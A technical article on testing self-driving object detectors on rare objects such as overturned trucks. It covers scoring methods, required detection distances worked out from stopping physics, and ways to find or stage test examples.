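# Testing Self-Driving Perception on Unusual Objects, by Distance and Image Position

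## How self-driving systems detect objects and what makes an object unusual

A self-driving system is the combination of sensors, computers and software that steers, accelerates and brakes a road vehicle in place of a human driver. Perception is the part that turns raw sensor readings into a description of the surroundings. It relies largely on an object detector, a program that finds objects in camera, lidar or radar data and gives each one a box, a class such as "car" or "pedestrian", and a confidence score. Detectors learn from large collections of labelled driving data and do best on the objects that appear most often in them. These collections contain many cars and pedestrians but very few overturned trucks or horse-drawn carts, which the vehicle must also stop for.

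### From one frame to the brake pedal

*The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) reports that for more than two decades, developers mostly built the path from sensor to brake as a chain of separate modules. Autoware's *Perception component design* documents an open-source stack of this kind. Following a single frame through the stack shows what information is kept from one stage to the next. Suppose the frame shows a truck lying on its side across the lane, 100 m ahead.

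The cameras supply an image, the lidars a cloud of 3D points, and the radars a list of objects. The detector uses only the current frame of this data. Autoware's *Perception component reference implementation design* specifies that it outputs a position, orientation, shape and class for each object. The class must come from a fixed list of twelve, which includes truck, trailer, animal, hazard and unknown but has no entry for a truck on its side. A tracker then matches the detections with those from earlier frames, gives each object an identity number and estimates its velocity. It publishes its results ten times a second by default and can keep tracking an object through a short gap in detection. The prediction stage uses the tracked objects and the lanes on a stored map to work out the paths each object may follow.

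The planning stage then decides whether to stop. Autoware's obstacle-stop module checks the object's type and how far it lies to the side of the planned path, then inserts a stopping point in front of it. The module also calculates the deceleration needed and cancels the stop if this exceeds a set limit, because it isn't designed for emergency braking, which a separate checker in the control stage handles. A detection that comes too late may therefore produce no planned stop at all, rather than a harsh one. The planner sends the controller a sequence of points, each with a position, a velocity and an acceleration. The controller derives a target acceleration from them, and a lookup table converts that into a brake pedal value, as Autoware's *Control component design* explains.

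By this point, the data no longer includes any of the image. *Li-ViP3D++* (2026) notes that interfaces between modules often carry only a few descriptors, such as position and velocity, and that errors accumulate from one stage to the next. If the detector reports the truck as two small cars, no later stage has the pixels needed to correct the mistake. Autoware partly guards against this by also sending the planner the raw lidar points that belong to obstacles, so the planner can register a solid object on the road even if the detector has not put a box around it.

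Newer systems divide the work less clearly between modules. Nebot and Berrio Perez describe an end-to-end model as one that takes in sensor data and outputs steering and acceleration directly, and they date Tesla's switch to such a design to 2024. The robotaxi company Waymo has merged its specialized modules into fewer, larger models. However, Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a component that fuses camera, lidar and radar inputs and still outputs explicit objects, which later parts of the system use to predict behaviour and generate trajectories. A tester can compare a list of objects with reality box by box, but has to judge a system that outputs only steering and acceleration by how it drives.

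### What each sensor measures

A camera records the colour and brightness of light arriving from each direction but does not measure distance. Lidar measures distance by timing laser pulses, and radar uses radio waves to measure both distance and how fast an object approaches or recedes. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes using lidar for 3D geometry, cameras for reading signs and the colours of traffic lights, and radar for velocity and for conditions such as heavy rain, fog or dust that obscure a camera's view.

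All of these sensors collect less information about an object as it gets farther away. The lidar in *M4World* (Cheng, Ye and colleagues, 2026), a system that generates synthetic driving data, takes 1,300 horizontal samples across 120 degrees. Neighbouring samples are therefore about 0.09 degrees apart, or 16 cm at 100 m. At that distance, about four columns of points would land on a tyre 60 cm across.

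For a camera, the pinhole relation gives the size of an object in the image:

image height (pixels) = focal length (pixels) × real height ÷ distance

One of the cameras in the same work has a 60-degree view and an image 1,024 pixels wide. If the 60 degrees run horizontally, its focal length is 512 ÷ tan 30°, or about 887 pixels. The truck on its side, 2.5 m high and 100 m away, is then 887 × 2.5 ÷ 100, or roughly 22 pixels high in the image. At 200 m it is 11 pixels high and covers a quarter of the area. A plank 10 cm thick at 100 m is less than one pixel high. Because an object's height in pixels depends on both its real height and its distance, a single image cannot determine the distance of an object whose real size is uncertain.

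### Scoring a detector

To score a detector, an evaluator compares its boxes with boxes that annotators have drawn around the real objects, using intersection over union (IoU), the overlap of the predicted and true boxes divided by their combined area. *TIDE* (Bolya, Foley and colleagues, 2020) sets out the usual rules. A detection counts as correct if it has the right class and an IoU above a threshold, often 0.5, and each real object can match only one detection. For example, suppose a truck and trailer seen from above are 16 m long, and the detector draws a box of the right width that covers only the rear 6 m. The IoU is 6 ÷ 16, or 0.375, so the detection fails at a threshold of 0.5, even though the box covers the end that a following car would hit.

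Suppose a frame contains ten real objects, and the detector finds eight of them and raises one false alarm. Recall is the share of real objects found, 8 ÷ 10 or 0.80. Precision is the share of detections that are correct, 8 ÷ 9 or 0.89. Both depend on the confidence threshold, because the system drops any detection that scores below it. In this example, the eight correct detections score 0.95, 0.92, 0.90, 0.85, 0.70, 0.60, 0.45 and 0.30, and the false alarm scores 0.75.

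| Confidence threshold | Objects found | False alarms | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 8 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| 0.35 | 7 | 1 | 0.70 | 0.88 |
| 0.80 | 4 | 0 | 0.40 | 1.00 |

Autoware uses the two lower thresholds, 0.2 for one of its camera detectors and 0.35 for its default lidar detector. A recall figure given without its threshold is therefore of little use for predicting what the vehicle will react to.

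Average precision (AP) summarizes performance across all confidence thresholds as the area under the curve of precision against recall. In the example, after the standard smoothing, precision is 1.00 over the first four tenths of recall, 0.89 over the next four, and zero over the last two because the detector never found two of the objects. AP is therefore 0.4 × 1.00 + 0.4 × 0.89, or about 0.76. Evaluators normally calculate AP for each class and take the mean (mAP), but the example pools the classes for simplicity. COCO, a widely used image benchmark, also averages over ten IoU thresholds from 0.50 to 0.95.

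Suppose the false alarm is a well-placed box around a horse-drawn cart, labelled "truck". Ordinary scoring counts this as two errors, a false alarm and a missed cart. Class-agnostic scoring ignores the label, so the detector is credited with finding nine of the ten objects with no false alarms. For a vehicle that needs to stop, the class-agnostic result is closer to what matters. Neither result shows whether the remaining missed object was a parked car at the kerb or a log in the lane.

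### Four kinds of unusual object

Researchers have usually catalogued unusual objects by example. Schmidt, Körner and Günnemann (2025), in *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases*, argue that such catalogues ignore the detector's training data. One catalogue lists a traffic jam as an anomaly, although some commercial systems operate only in traffic jams. They instead define a corner case as a sensor reading x with true label y for which P(x, y) ≈ 0, where P is the distribution of the training data. Fog is a corner case for a detector trained on Cityscapes, a street-scene dataset without bad weather, but stops being one once foggy images are added to the training set. This definition seems right, but it is hard for outside testers to apply because they rarely know what the training set contains. A practical alternative is to sort objects by the way they are likely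 to be rare.

Some unusual objects belong to a rare type, such as horse-drawn carts. *Towards Long-Tailed 3D Detection* (2022) pointed out that benchmarks have long concentrated on a few common classes and neglected others, such as debris and strollers. Training can even teach a detector to reject these neglected objects. *Addressing Open-set Object Detection for Autonomous Driving perception* (Bunel, Guériau and colleagues, 2024) traces how this happens in Faster R-CNN, a common two-stage detector. The first stage proposes boxes, and in training it learns to accept those that overlap a labelled object with an IoU above 0.7 and reject the rest. The second stage sorts the proposals into the known classes or "background". Both stages therefore learn to treat an unlabelled cart in the training images as background.

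One remedy is to have the detector's first stage estimate how well a box fits an object, which generalizes better to unfamiliar shapes, and then recover high-scoring boxes from those treated as background. This method also checks whether the ground just below the box is drivable. A cruder method uses lidar. Autoware can group neighbouring lidar points into an object without any label, though its tracker does not rely on the size or orientation of such clusters.

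A tanker with a mirror finish is unusual in a different way. Trucks are among the most common objects on the road, but few look like this one. In a camera image, its side shows mostly reflected road and sky, and the polished curve can deflect laser pulses away from the lidar. Unusual size alone can have a similar effect. Jiang, Najibi and colleagues (2022), in *Improving the Intra-class Long-tail in 3D Detection via Rare Example Mining*, found that 96% of vehicles in Waymo's public dataset measured between 3 and 7 m, and that a detector with an AP of 0.90 on those vehicles had an AP of 0.60 on larger ones. Regional differences also matter. *Autonomous Driving Research Requires a Community-Driven Data Paradigm* (2026) reports a test in which SAM3, a recent general-purpose model for outlining objects in images, failed on regionally distinctive emergency vehicles.

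Cheng and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that missing examples cause such failures. They studied trucks that haul large trees, whose branches hide almost the whole vehicle from behind, and found fewer than five clips of them in hundreds of thousands of hours of driving. A detector trained on 50,000 real clips found 1.0% of 99 labelled boxes around such trucks. Adding 500 synthetic clips to the training data raised this to 69.7%. The detector's mAP on ordinary objects went from 66.7% to 66.8%, so the overall score showed neither the failure nor the improvement. The 99 boxes presumably come from a handful of trucks, so the 69.7% is weak evidence of how well the detector would find other unusual loads.

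An object with familiar parts can still be unusual because of its pose or arrangement. A truck on its side shows the camera its roof or chassis, with the wheels in the wrong place, so what the detector has learned about how a truck's appearance relates to its height and heading no longer applies. A pickup towed backwards has a normal shape but travels tail first. One of the rarest objects Jiang and colleagues found was a motorcycle underneath a trailer.

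Lastly, an ordinary object can appear in an unusual setting or in unusual light. *Corner Cases for Visual Perception in Automated Driving* (2021) gives the example of a tree in the middle of the street. Trees in training images stand beside roads, so a detector can learn to use the roadside as a cue for recognizing them. Detectors vary in this, and Schmidt and colleagues observe that a model that doesn't use location would have no trouble with the tree. Low sun, fog and overexposure instead change the whole image, including the objects the detector normally recognizes best.

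These kinds can overlap, as when a tanker overturns at night. They are also slow to collect because, as *Dash2Sim* (2026) notes, each extra hour of fleet driving brings mostly common scenes. A detector can also miss an unusual object for reasons other than its being unusual. Jiang and colleagues separate rare objects, for which the detector lacks examples, from hard ones, which give the sensors too little data because they are distant or partly hidden. They ran five detectors that differed only in their starting values and selected objects on which the five disagreed. Large vehicles made up 13.7% of the selected objects. When the researchers kept only objects within 50 m and with more than 200 lidar points, the share rose to 24.6%, compared with 2.6% in a random draw. If a detector misses an overturned truck at 150 m, the truck could be either rare or hard. Telling which requires testing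 the detector on an ordinary truck at 150 m and an overturned one close by.

### The ways a detection can fail

Six errors cover most of what can go wrong between the object and the planner:

1. A miss. No box above the confidence threshold covers the object.
2. A wrong class. The box fits but the label does not, which can change the vehicle's behaviour: Autoware has a separate setting for how far to the side an object of unknown type may be and still trigger a stop.
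3. A wrong size or distance. The system knows that a truck is there and places its rear end several metres from where it is.
4. One object split in two, such as a cab and a trailer that come out as separate vehicles.
5. A false alarm. The vehicle may brake for a shadow.
6. A correct detection followed by a wrong motion forecast. The towed pickup has the right box and the right class, and the prediction stage sends it off in the direction its bonnet points.

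Standard tools catch some of these errors better than others. Bolya and colleagues sort errors into wrong class, poor box position, both together, duplicates, false alarms on background and outright misses. They weigh each type by correcting it alone and measuring how much AP rises, which shows its effect on the score but not its danger on the road. Such an analysis can almost miss a split object. If a 16 m truck is detected as an 11 m box and a 5 m box, the longer one has an IoU of 0.69 and counts as a correct detection, while the shorter one, at 0.31, counts as a badly placed box. The analysis misses the wrong forecast entirely, because every box in every frame is correct. Finding that error requires comparing the predicted path with the one the object then followed.

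## Working out how far ahead and where an object must be detected

A detector that misses an overturned truck at 150 m may still detect it in time, depending on the vehicle's stopping distance. A car at 50 km/h can stop in about 30 m, which leaves about 120 m in which to detect the obstacle. A loaded truck at motorway speed in the rain may need more than 150 m to stop.

The required detection distance is the distance at which a system must detect an object for the vehicle to stop or steer clear in time. For a stationary object in the lane and a vehicle that only brakes:

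required detection distance = speed × (confirmation time + system delay) + speed² ÷ (2 × deceleration)

A vehicle's stopping distance is the distance it travels before it starts to slow plus its braking distance. A car at 100 km/h travels 27.8 m every second. If it takes 1 s to react and then brakes at 6 m/s², it needs 27.8 + 64.4, or about 92 m, measured from the front bumper. A tester must add any gap the vehicle should leave when it stops and, if measuring from a camera mounted further back, the distance from the camera to the bumper.

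### What goes into the delay

Confirmation time is needed because a car that reacted to single detections would brake for every false alarm. Suppose the tracker requires three detections in a row at ten frames a second. The third comes 0.2 s after the first, and up to 0.1 s can pass between the object coming into range and the next frame, so confirmation takes up to 0.3 s.

That assumes the detector never misses. If it finds the object in 90% of frames, a run of three takes 3.7 frames on average. At 50% it takes 14 frames, or 1.4 s, in which a car at 100 km/h covers 39 m. These averages treat misses as independent, but successive frames look much alike, so a detector that misses an object once will probably miss it again, and on some approaches the run will take far longer. A car therefore tends to need more distance to detect an unusual object than an ordinary one in the same place.

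System delay includes computing time and brake delay. *A Faster and More Reliable Middleware for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) measured an average of 522 ms from perception to decision on a vehicle running Autoware, including 369 ms spent passing messages between programs. An average understates the slow cases, so a tester should use a high percentile. Truck air brakes then need time to build pressure, for which the US road safety regulator NHTSA allows 0.45 s in its stopping-distance equation in *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Air Brake Systems* (2013). Because the deceleration rises steadily over that time, the delay adds about as much stopping distance as 0.2 s of travel at the initial speed.

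The total delay is 1 s, made up of 0.3 s for confirmation, 0.5 s for computing and 0.2 s for the brakes. *Perception and Sensing for Autonomous Vehicles Under Adverse Weather Conditions* (2021) cites an assumed reaction time of 0.5 s for automated vehicles, which would cut the distance travelled before braking by 14 m at 100 km/h. Anyone testing a particular vehicle should measure its delay.

Delay can also make driving worse. In the simulator tests in *SWIFT* (2026), a driving score fell from 75.6 with a control delay of 100 ms to 50.2 at 500 ms and 11.3 at 1 s. Longer delays also meant fewer decisions, only one a second in the slowest case. The scores therefore don't isolate the effect of delay, since a system can take 1 s to respond and still update its plan ten times a second.

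### Stopping distances for cars and trucks

Tyre grip limits a car's deceleration to the friction coefficient times 9.8 m/s². *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026) uses a coefficient of 0.75 for dry asphalt, which allows 7.4 m/s², so braking at 6 m/s² leaves some margin.

For a loaded truck, a deceleration of 5 m/s² is reasonable on a dry road. The US stopping-distance limit of 250 feet (76 m) from 60 mph (97 km/h) implies about 5.1 m/s², and six tractors in the data that manufacturers gave NHTSA stopped in 67 to 68 m. However, according to NHTSA's 2009 rule, the test uses an unbraked trailer and does not directly reflect how a whole tractor-trailer stops on the road. Truck manufacturers also told the agency that, among trucks in crashes where braking was the main way to avoid the collision, 45% had brakes below standard. At 4 m/s², a truck traveling at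 105 km/h needs 135 m to stop, compared with 114 m at 5 m/s².

Wet roads can double stopping distance, according to *2.6 Controlling Speed* in Georgia DDS's commercial drivers' manual, so the wet rows below halve the deceleration. This is a cautious assumption, and measured figures for the vehicle and its tyres are preferable if the tester has them.

| Vehicle and speed | Road | Deceleration | Distance covered in 1 s | Braking distance | Required detection distance |
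|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car, 50 km/h | Dry | 6 m/s² | 14 m | 16 m | 30 m |
| Car, 50 km/h | Wet | 3 m/s² | 14 m | 32 m | 46 m |
| Car, 100 km/h | Dry | 6 m/s² | 28 m | 64 m | 92 m |
| Car, 100 km/h | Wet | 3 m/s² | 28 m | 129 m | 156 m |
| Loaded truck, 105 km/h | Dry | 5 m/s² | 29 m | 85 m | 114 m |
| Loaded truck, 105 km/h | Wet | 2.5 m/s² | 29 m | 170 m | 199 m |

Doubling the speed doubles the distance covered during the delay before braking but quadruples the braking distance. A faster computer therefore reduces the total stopping distance by a larger proportion at low speed.

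Truck developers quote longer distances. *TruckDrive* (Ghilotti, Palladin and colleagues, 2026), which presents a highway dataset from the truck developer Torc Robotics and Princeton University, states that a fully loaded truck at 120 km/h needs over 150 to 200 m to stop. The formula gives 144 m for braking at 5 m/s² and 172 m at 4 m/s², so the paper's range suits a truck with brakes in ordinary rather than new condition. The paper adds that a perception range of 80 m gives such a truck only 2.4 s. If the truck first detects an obstacle at 80 m, takes 1 s to react and brakes at 5 m/s², it hits the obstacle at about 91 km/h.

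Both Ghilotti and colleagues and Khoche, Pereira Sánchez and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Long-Range 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Vehicles*, want perception beyond 300 m. Both allow for more than emergency braking. Khoche and colleagues take the figure from a safety framework that allows for comfortable deceleration. A truck at 105 km/h that first detects an obstacle at 300 m can stop by braking at a gentle 1.6 m/s². Ghilotti and colleagues want enough range to plan 5 to 10 s ahead, and a vehicle at 120 km/h travels 333 m in 10 s. A system that detects an overturned truck at 220 m can therefore avoid the crash without meeting its developer's range target.

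The truck developer Aurora reports a lidar range of more than 450 m in *Seeing with superhuman clarity* (2026) and says its next generation will reach 1,000 m. At 65 mph (105 km/h), a truck covers 1,000 m in 34 s. These sensor ranges set an upper limit on detection distance, but they do not show how far away the software recognizes a loose tyre as something to avoid.

### Steering, slowing down and braking gently

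A vehicle can sometimes steer round an object in a shorter distance than it needs to stop. To move 3.5 m into the next lane, it must accelerate sideways for the first half of the manoeuvre and straighten up during the second half, which takes 2 × √(3.5 ÷ sideways acceleration) seconds. At 3 m/s² this is 2.2 s. Including the 1 s delay, a car at 100 km/h needs about 88 m to change lanes, slightly less than the 92 m it needs to stop. At 50 km/h, changing lanes takes about 44 m, while stopping takes only 30 m.

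The advantage of steering over braking grows with speed because the distance needed to steer around an object grows only in proportion to speed. *Indy Autonomous Challenge* (2022), a study of racing cars, found that the detection distance needed for a swerve levelled off at about 100 m above 200 km/h. Road vehicles have less grip. A car at 100 km/h needs 132 m at a sideways acceleration of 1 m/s², which is the aim for an ordinary lane change in vehicle rules from the UN body UNECE. Steering also depends on a clear neighbouring lane and on knowing where the object ends, so a tester should not use it to excuse late detection unless the test checks both.

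Slowing down is the more dependable remedy. Turned round, the formula gives the highest speed that a detection distance allows:

maximum speed = deceleration × (√(delay² + 2 × distance ÷ deceleration) − delay)

A car that detects an object at 80 m can drive at 92 km/h on a dry road and 69 km/h on a wet one, if rain does not also shorten its detection distance. The wet-road speed is a quarter lower, slightly less than the one-third reduction that the Georgia manual recommends. Aurora's trucks also slow down when dust or fog reduces visibility.

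In towns, parked vehicles and buildings often limit how far away a car can detect an object. *On Assumptions with Respect to Occlusions in Urban Environments* (Graubohm, Salem and colleagues, 2023) calculates the speeds at which a car could still stop for a person stepping out from behind a parked vehicle. Even without worst-case assumptions, these speeds were far lower than normal. A better detector cannot solve this, because the person is hidden until they step out.

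The more gently a car brakes, the farther away it must detect an object. At 2 m/s², a car at 100 km/h needs 221 m, which is more clear view than some roads offer. US highway designers assume a driver who reacts in 2.5 s and brakes at 3.4 m/s², which requires 183 m of clear view at 100 km/h. Planners such as Autoware's cancel stops that would need more than a set deceleration, so a tester should use that limit in the formula unless a separate emergency system can brake harder.

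### Where in the view the danger lies

So far the object has been in the vehicle's own lane. Now suppose another vehicle approaches from the side at right angles, and both hold their speed. With T seconds left before they collide, the test vehicle is (own speed × T) from the crossing point and the other vehicle is (other speed × T) from it. The bearing is the angle between straight ahead and the other vehicle, and its tangent is:

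tan(bearing) = (other speed × T) ÷ (own speed × T) = other speed ÷ own speed

T cancels out, so the bearing stays the same until the collision or until one of the vehicles changes speed. In the image, the other vehicle stays in one place and grows. A method that finds moving objects by their sideways movement across the image gets almost no signal from a vehicle on a collision course.

At equal speeds the tangent is 1 and the bearing is 45 degrees. The camera model in TruckDrive has a horizontal field of view of 52.8 degrees, or 26.4 degrees to each side. When it points straight ahead, a crossing vehicle on a collision course is in view only if it travels at less than half the test vehicle's speed. A test set with only forward images of this width therefore contains no collision course between two vehicles crossing at equal speed, however many images it has. The TruckDrive truck carries at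 least eleven cameras, so others cover the sides.

The crossing vehicle is also farther away than the crossing point. The test vehicle must react by the time it is one stopping distance from that point, when the distance between the vehicles is the stopping distance divided by the cosine of the bearing. For two cars at 50 km/h on a dry road, this is 30 m ÷ cos 45°, or 42 m.

Objects in the lane ahead appear in a small part of the image. On a flat road, the base of an object lies below the horizon by focal length × camera height ÷ distance. The TruckDrive camera's image is 3,848 pixels wide, which puts its focal length at about 3,880 pixels. Mounted 2.5 m above the road, the camera shows the road surface from 114 m to the horizon in 85 of the image's 2,168 rows. If the front of the truck dips by one degree, the horizon moves by 68 rows. Test zones should therefore follow the road and the horizon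 rather than fixed rows in the image.

These objects also grow slowly in the image at first. Seen from a truck approaching at 105 km/h, at ten frames a second, an overturned truck 2.5 m high is 32 pixels tall at 300 m and grows by a third of a pixel per frame. At 30 m it grows by about 30 pixels per frame. If the bounding box is one pixel too tall at 300 m, the error is as large as three frames of growth.

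Bends shift the lane sideways in the image. On a curve of constant radius, the bearing of an object in the same lane, in radians, is its distance along the road divided by twice the radius. If the radius is 1,000 m, an object 199 m ahead is about 6 degrees off centre.

The table below shows the required detection distances, calculated with the delay and decelerations from the earlier table. The child runs at 10 km/h, a speed that Graubohm and colleagues consider realistic for young children. This is twice the speed in the standard tests they describe. A system's reliable detection distance is the greatest distance at which it detects the object with a stated quality and probability. The system meets the requirement if this distance is at least the one shown in the table. The delay includes 0.3 s for the tracker to confirm an object. A tester who measures detection at confirmation, rather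 than at the detector's first report, should subtract this 0.3 s from the delay.

| Situation | Distance to the object, dry road | Distance to the object, wet road | Bearing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car at 50 km/h, child running across at 10 km/h | 31 m | 47 m | 11° |
| Car at 50 km/h, another car crossing at 50 km/h | 42 m | 65 m | 45° |
| Car crossing a junction at 20 km/h, another car crossing at 50 km/h | 22 m | 29 m | 68° |
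| Car at 100 km/h, lost cargo in its lane | 92 m | 156 m | 0° on a straight road, 3° to 4° on a 1,000 m bend |
| Loaded truck at 105 km/h, overturned truck in its lane | 114 m | 199 m | 0° on a straight road, 3° to 6° on a 1,000 m bend |

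## Choosing unusual objects and collecting examples of them

A detection requirement needs to specify the object as well as the distance. A car at 100 km/h must detect lost cargo 92 m ahead, but that cargo could be a mattress or a ladder, and the same detector may find one at twice the distance of the other. A tester therefore needs a list of specific objects and examples of each at the relevant distances and image positions.

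### Drawing up the list

The operational design domain is the set of roads, speeds, weather and times of day in which the developer intends the system to drive, and it limits which objects belong on the list. A truck that stays on motorways will rarely meet a pushchair but may well meet shredded tyres. Formats such as the British specification BSI PAS 1883 help a tester work through the domain systematically. However, *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021) notes that the layered models for describing traffic scenes leave out properties such as surface materials, which affect radar reflections. The tester has to add these, for example by listing a matt black trailer and a polished one separately.

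Fleet logs show what vehicles in the domain encounter. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) searched 6.39 million miles of Waymo's driving logs for rare situations. It applied rules for categories such as debris and special vehicles to labels generated by Waymo's software, and used Gemini, Google's AI model, to look for particular objects. The automated search kept 6,888 miles, about 0.1% of the total, and human reviewers rejected 70% of that, leaving 0.03%. The categories are a good start for a list of unusual objects, but the 0.03% probably underestimates how often rare situations occur. Reviewers saw only what the search had kept, and the debris rules would miss a ladder on the road if the software had failed to label it.

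Crash and recall reports add objects that other vehicles have already failed to detect. Published taxonomies are another source. *Corner Cases for Visual Perception in Automated Driving* sorts cases by level, from faulty pixels to whole scenarios, and describes examples in enough detail to stage them, such as a bear in the middle of a residential street. It covers only cameras, but Bogdoll, Guneshka and Zöllner (2022) reproduce a version extended to lidar and radar in *One Ontology to Rule Them All*. That version includes black cars that disappear from lidar data.

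*SearchAD* (Embacher, Uhrig and colleagues, 2026) provides the most practical ready-made list, with 90 rare classes such as wheelchairs, boat trailers and steamrollers. It also includes animal statues, which are good tests for false alarms. It has no class for an overturned vehicle or a loose tyre, so it cannot replace the other sources.

Each entry should give the object's pose, size, material and setting as well as its type. A tester can stage or search for a "truck on its side, roof towards the camera, in the vehicle's own lane, in the rain, at 199 m", but "truck" alone is too vague to test.

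### Hand-made lists and distance from the training data

A hand-made taxonomy contains only what its makers thought of, and it doesn't account for a particular detector's training data, which may already include thousands of steamrollers. Schmidt and colleagues instead define corner cases relative to the training data, and they distinguish two types. A semantic corner case is an unfamiliar object in an otherwise familiar image. A co-variate corner case is an image that shows known objects but is unfamiliar as a whole, for example because of fog.

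One method measures how unfamiliar a whole image is by passing it through a trained network, averaging the resulting features into one vector, and calculating that vector's distance from the 50th-nearest vector in the training set. With Cityscapes as the training set, this distance was greater for an image of Indian streets than for a Cityscapes image in 99.8% of comparisons. A similar score ranked foggy images as less familiar than clear ones in 68% of comparisons for the lightest fog and 98.5% for the densest. The lightest fog also did the least harm to a model that labels every pixel, which scored 75.8 in the lightest fog and 68.5 in the densest. At least in this test, distance from the training data was a fair guide to where a model would do badly.

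This definition misses dangers that are not rare. A child stepping out from behind a parked car may appear many times in the training data and still belong in a test plan. The definition also applies to single frames, in which a pickup towed backwards looks much like one facing the camera. It does not depend on where the object is, so an unfamiliar sculpture counts equally on the pavement and in the lane. *Towards Corner Case Detection for Autonomous Driving* (2019) avoids that problem by requiring a relevant object in a relevant location, though someone then has to decide what is relevant.

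A tester with access to the training data should use both approaches, writing the list by hand so that it covers dangerous objects, then checking how familiar each one is and testing the least familiar most thoroughly. Outside testers usually can't check familiarity, so they have only the list.

### Searching fleet recordings

The examples can come from four sources:

| Source | Realism | Cost | Control of distance and position | Main bias |
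|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fleet recordings | Real sensors, roads and objects | Low to record if a fleet exists, high to search and label | None | Favours objects that the search method recognizes |
| Test track | Real sensors, sometimes with imitation objects | High for each approach | Exact and repeatable | Few backgrounds and lighting conditions |
| Real scenes with added objects | Real background, doubtful edges and shadows | Low | Good where the scene has room | Favours hazards that are easy to insert and recognize |
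| Simulated or generated scenes | Varies and is hard to measure | Low for each clip, high to set up | Exact in a simulator, needs checking in a learned model | Favours what the generator draws well |

The obvious way to search recordings is to type in the name of the object. To measure how well this works, Embacher and colleagues first had people establish the right answers by inspecting 423,798 images from 11 datasets, at more than a minute each on average. They then tested the search methods on roughly 79,000 images set aside for the purpose. For a class that appears in ten images, the top ten results from the best search model would contain about two of them. Searching with example pictures instead of text did worse. The mistakes included returning images with dirty windscreens in searches for fog. Text search can collect some examples with little effort, but finding none is very weak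 evidence that the fleet encountered none.

The rare-example mining that Jiang and colleagues developed at Waymo needs no list, because it looks for unusual members of a familiar class:

1. Train a detector on a small set of labelled recordings, then run it on those and on a much larger unlabelled set.
2. For each box the detector draws, cut out the matching part of its internal feature map and compress it into a short vector, x.
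3. Train a normalizing flow, a network that estimates the probability density p(x) of any such vector.
4. Score each object as −log p(x), so that vehicles unlike most others score highest.
5. Send the highest-scoring objects to people, who label each one through the whole recording.

The flow works by learning a reversible function that turns each vector x into a point z, such that the points follow a simple bell curve of known density. Then:

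log p(x) = log p(z) + log |det(dz/dx)|

The last term corrects for how much the function stretches or squeezes the space around x.

Large vehicles made up 30.6% of the objects this method selected, compared with 2.6% in a random draw. A detector that used human labels for about 16% of the data performed as well as one trained on all the labels, for both ordinary and large vehicles. Some of the rarest "objects" turned out to be labelling mistakes, so people need to check the results.

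### Finding objects the detector never noticed

Rare-example mining and searches for low-confidence detections can find only objects for which the detector drew a box. If the detector treats a log as part of the road, both methods miss it. The version of Waymo's method that found the most large vehicles also discards objects beyond 50 m, because they may be hard to detect rather than rare, so its results include no objects in the 92 to 199 m range that fast vehicles need.

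A second sensor can reveal some of the missing objects. A tester can look for clusters of lidar points that stand above the road where the camera detector reported nothing, and for camera detections with no match in the lidar detector's output. This requires a separate detector for each sensor and does not help with an object that both miss, such as a distant plank that is less than a pixel high and lies between the laser pulses.

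Even with one sensor, a tester can find missed objects by looking back from later frames. Suppose a car travelling at 100 km/h first detects a stationary overturned truck at 60 m. The tester can use the car's recorded motion to work out where the truck was in every earlier frame. About 1.2 s before the detection, the truck was 92 m away, which is the required detection distance on a dry road. Five seconds before the detection, it was 199 m away. At ten frames a second, those five seconds provide 50 frames in which the detector missed the truck, each with a known distance and image position, as long as nothing blocked the view. The method is harder to apply to moving objects, and it fails for objects the detector never finds, even close up.

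*Finding Label and Model Errors in Perception Data With Learned Observation Assertions* (Kang, Arechiga and colleagues, 2022) describes Fixy, a program used mainly to find objects that human labellers missed. Fixy links overlapping boxes from different sources, then across frames. It learns from existing labels which sizes and speeds are normal, and ranks the most plausible unlabelled objects first. It found up to 75% of the errors in the datasets tested. One missing label was for a black truck within 25 m of the vehicle. Fixy may rank unusual objects too low, though, because an abnormal size makes an object look less plausible. Leaving size out of the score would be sensible when searching for such objects.

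Comparing two searches also gives a rough estimate of how many objects both missed. If a camera search finds 40 objects, a lidar search finds 30 and 24 appear in both, the estimated total is 40 × 30 ÷ 24, or 50. Together the searches found 46, so both missed about four. This assumes that the searches miss objects independently. But both tend to miss the same small, dark or distant objects, so the true total is probably higher.

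Automatic selection also distorts how often each kind of object appears. Embacher and colleagues report that rare classes are often about ten times as frequent in the preselected dataset CODA as in their unfiltered images, and they warn that preselection can drop difficult cases. Having people label a random sample of frames avoids this bias, but the labels can still contain errors. *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026) found that most label errors in KITTI, a widely used driving dataset, involve small objects, which are often distant in driving images.

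### Staging objects on a test track

On a test track, the tester can put the object at an exact position and repeat the approach. An overturned truck is worth testing with three runs of the same approach: one with the truck on its side, one with an upright truck in the same place to separate the effect of pose from that of distance, and one with an empty lane to reveal false alarms.

Twenty approaches to an object on one afternoon share the same road surface, background and light, so they are weak evidence of how perception performs elsewhere. Imitation objects also need checking with every sensor, because a foam copy of a concrete block may look right on camera but reflect radar quite differently.

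### Adding hazards to real scenes

Editing an object into a real recording keeps the original road, traffic and light, so a tester can compare the same scene with and without the object. *ExceptionDrive* (Luo, Sun and colleagues, 2026) built such pairs from nuScenes, a public driving dataset. Combining 850 scenes with 21 hazard tasks, such as a blocked lane or a collapsed road surface, gave 17,850 candidates. A vision-language model, which takes images and text as input, selected 3,446 of these as suitable, chose where each hazard should go, and wrote the editing instructions. An image editor then changed only the chosen region in each relevant camera view.

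The full collection has 12,440 pairs, of which 3,181 passed an automated review. The other 9,259 either failed the review or never went through it. People checked 168 of the pairs that passed and accepted 163.

The researchers then ran seven driving planners on both versions of each scene. They marked each hazard as a region on the ground and counted a plan as unsafe if the vehicle's body would enter that region. The planners' unsafe rates ranged from 78% to 92%. Luo and colleagues give no comparable rate for the original scenes, so these figures don't show whether the hazards changed how often the planners' paths entered the regions. For example, a rate of 78% would mean that a planner avoided some hazards if 95% of its original paths crossed the same regions, but the hazards may have made no difference if 78% did.

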